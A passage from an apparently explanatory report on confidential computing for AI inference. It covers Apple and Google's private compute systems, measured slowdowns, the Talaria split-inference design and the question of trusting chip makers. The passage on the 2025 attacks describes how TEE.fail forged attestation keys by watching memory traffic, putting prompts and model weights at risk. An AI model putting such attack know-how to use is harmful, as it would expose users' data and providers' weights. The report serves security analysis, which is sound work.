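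Google also hired the security firm NCC Group, whose ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the system. NCC Group (2025) excluded the AMD platform from its review and assumed that the underlying hardware worked. The review covered "AI Safety Modules", which suggests that Google screens requests inside the protected system. Screening is easier there than with encrypted inference because the server holds the text in readable form, and it could reduce the conflict between keeping queries private and monitoring them.

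| System | Stage by late 2026 | Hides the client's data from | Promise about the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute, Apple's machines | In service since 2024 | Apple | None |
| Private Cloud Compute, Google's machines | In use since summer 2026 | Apple and Google | None |
| Private AI Compute | In service since November 2025 | Google | None |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Published design | Model owner and machine owner | Hidden from the machine owner and the client |

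Christoffel (2026) reported in July, in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, that Apple was already using Google's machines for some features and had added a notice to inform users. By 18 September, Apple had released its new operating system with a much more capable Siri, according to Klosowski (2026) in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access in iOS*.

The large services therefore protect users' data first. This suits Apple and Google, which sell phones and can advertise privacy. A company that runs its most valuable model on rented machines has more reason to protect the weights.

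### Measured overheads

Confidential hardware slows inference by a few per cent to about 20 per cent in most published tests, though poorly configured software can make the slowdown much worse.

| Graphics processors | Model and workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15 per cent |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17 per cent |
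| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, mostly generating text | 1.5 per cent |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, mostly generating text | About 3 per cent |

The H100 results come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The paper reports speed losses of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, but it calculates them as percentages of the protected speed. Mistral-7B fell from 1,459 tokens a second to 1,239, a loss of 15 per cent of the original speed.

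Wang and colleagues also report that the first token took 22 to 28 per cent longer to arrive. That figure is weak evidence about normal use because, judging by their numbers, requests came in at least five times faster than the server could answer them, so most of the wait was queueing. When they held the number of simultaneous requests fixed, a typical Mistral-7B request took 12 to 16 per cent longer.

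*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a smaller loss on H100s, 4 to 8 per cent, which shrank with longer inputs and larger batches of requests. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern for Llama-3.1-8B on the newer H200. Each exchange between the main processor and the graphics processor has a fixed overhead, which matters less when the exchange starts more work.

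Asad and Grunseid looked for the source of this overhead on the B200, a more recent chip. Sending one instruction to the graphics processor took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions for each step of text generation, protection made each step 2.4 times slower. When they bundled the instructions and sent them all at once, the slowdown was 4 per cent. Standard software, which often doesn't bundle them, lost 30 to 40 per cent in some of their tests.

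Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from low overhead figures, and they chose favourable settings for their headline results. But they ran each comparison on the same machine with the protection on and off, and even their worst results are far better than anything cryptography offers. With a 3 per cent loss of speed, an hour's work takes about two minutes longer. The same work would take nearly 14 months with fully encrypted inference, which is roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference.

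### Talaria

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Talaria, a system that divides a language model between a confidential virtual machine and an ordinary cloud server. Talaria keeps the client's text in the virtual machine and the weights on the server, so the provider doesn't need to load a complete model into a separate virtual machine for each client.

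The server multiplies by the weights, and the virtual machine does everything else, including softmax and the choice of each token. The virtual machine masks its numbers before sending them, as Delphi's client does, but it can remove the masks without homomorphic encryption. Suppose the server's weights are 3 and 4 and the private inputs are 5 and 6, so the correct result is 39:

1. During set-up, the virtual machine sends the server a public pattern, (1, 2). The server multiplies it by the weights and returns 1·3 + 2·4 = 11.
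2. For each new token, the virtual machine picks a secret number, say 10, and multiplies the pattern by it to get the mask (10, 20). It adds the mask to the inputs and sends 15 and 26.
3. The server calculates 3·15 + 4·26 = 149.
4. The virtual machine subtracts 10·11 = 110 and gets 39.

The 11 isn't enough to determine two weights. In the real system, the virtual machine uses many patterns, by default half as many as the layer has inputs, and mixes them at random for each token.

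But the provider knows the patterns, and they don't cover every combination of the inputs, so part of the information reaches the server unmasked. Adding patterns would hide more of the client's text but reveal more about the weights. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off in an appendix, which weakens the paper's broader claim that the provider can't tell one prompt from another.

Talaria's developers tested it against TokenInfer, a published program that reconstructs text from a model's intermediate numbers. On Qwen3-8B, the program recovered an average of 97.56 per cent of prompt tokens without Talaria and 1.34 per cent with it. For the model's replies, the figure fell from 97.51 to 1.25 per cent. With the same random seed, the model gave identical answers with and without Talaria. For a text of 256 tokens, the virtual machine needed 8.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16.2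 for one that held the whole model.

TokenInfer fails against Talaria in these figures, but another program might do better. When Huang and colleagues reduced the patterns to 1 per cent of the number of inputs, which left almost everything unmasked, TokenInfer still recovered only about 6 per cent of the tokens. That suggests the program handles partly masked data badly, so its failure is weak evidence that the text is safe.

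Talaria also assumes that the provider and the client both follow the protocol and that the confidential virtual machine is secure. If the hardware fails, both the model's weights and the client's data are at risk. Huang and colleagues exclude physical attacks, supply-chain tampering and side channels, which are indirect leaks through signals such as timing or memory use. The virtual machine must also hide its work from the client, who could otherwise solve for the weights, so the provider chooses the machine's software and the client only verifies it.

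### Trusting the chip maker

A manufacturer that certifies its processors' signing keys could also certify a false key. InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter who calls it an "obvious risk" that the manufacturer holds the keys and could share access, willingly or under compulsion. A government that can give a chip maker secret orders might therefore obtain prompts or weights without the provider's knowledge.

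Having another company check the attestation helps only if that company is independent of the chip manufacturer. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product that uses an Intel service to check attestations. The service is independent of Cohere, but when the product runs on Intel processors, Intel also makes the chip and certifies its key.

Cryptographic protocols don't require users to trust the maker of a confidential processor, but users still have to trust whoever wrote the software, and the protocols run on ordinary processors from the same few manufacturers. A confidential processor is harder for outsiders to check for faults than an ordinary one, because it is designed so that even its owner can't read what is inside.

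### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that defeat confidential processors by interfering with or observing the connection to their memory. The attacker needs physical access to the machine but not expensive equipment. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix built the equipment for TEE.fail for less than $1,000. TEE.fail works on DDR5, the memory that current servers use, whereas the other two attacks worked on an older type.

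Current processors encrypt the same data at the same memory location in the same way each time, so someone who watches the memory traffic can recognise repeated values. TEE.fail used this weakness to obtain a processor's attestation keys, which let an attacker sign false statements about which software is running. It also showed that an attacker could make an unprotected NVIDIA graphics processor appear protected.

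Forged attestation threatens both the user's data and the model's weights. A clinic would encrypt its notes for a program that passes them to the attacker, and a key service would give the attacker the key to the weights. An attacker who has extracted one signing key can keep forging attestations until the manufacturer or the people who check them stop accepting that key.

AMD replied that SEV-SNP isn't meant to stop physical attacks and that it didn't plan a fix. Intel also said that such attacks were outside its products' scope, and that fuller memory protection would raise costs considerably. NVIDIA pointed to physical security at data centres. The researchers suggested software changes that would reduce the risk but expected them to slow programs down. When they published, they had no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory.

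Intel's original SGX used stronger memory encryption, which varied with each write to memory. However, MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that early systems of this kind had tight memory limits. A large language model needs far more memory than they could protect.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a company worried about remote intruders, but it fits badly with the promise to hide data from the machine's owner, who has physical access. Asad and Grunseid list people with physical access among the threats that confidential computing addresses, but they tested only its speed.

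Apple's arrangement with Google makes forgery harder. Apple keeps a public record of every Google machine in the system, and for the most sensitive components it requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers. A stolen Intel key alone should therefore not be enough to make an iPhone accept a fake machine. Apple doesn't mention TEE.fail, and its precautions don't fix the weakness in the memory encryption, so someone inside the data centre might still be able to attack a genuine machine. If one of the two manufacturers is Google, the second attestation adds little protection against Google itself.

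The risk to the weights depends heavily on where the machine is. A provider that installs its model in a customer's building gives the customer unlimited time alone with the hardware, a situation that Intel and AMD exclude from their guarantees. In a guarded data centre, an attacker first has to reach the machine without being noticed, and the hardware still protects against remote intruders and administrators who misuse their accounts.
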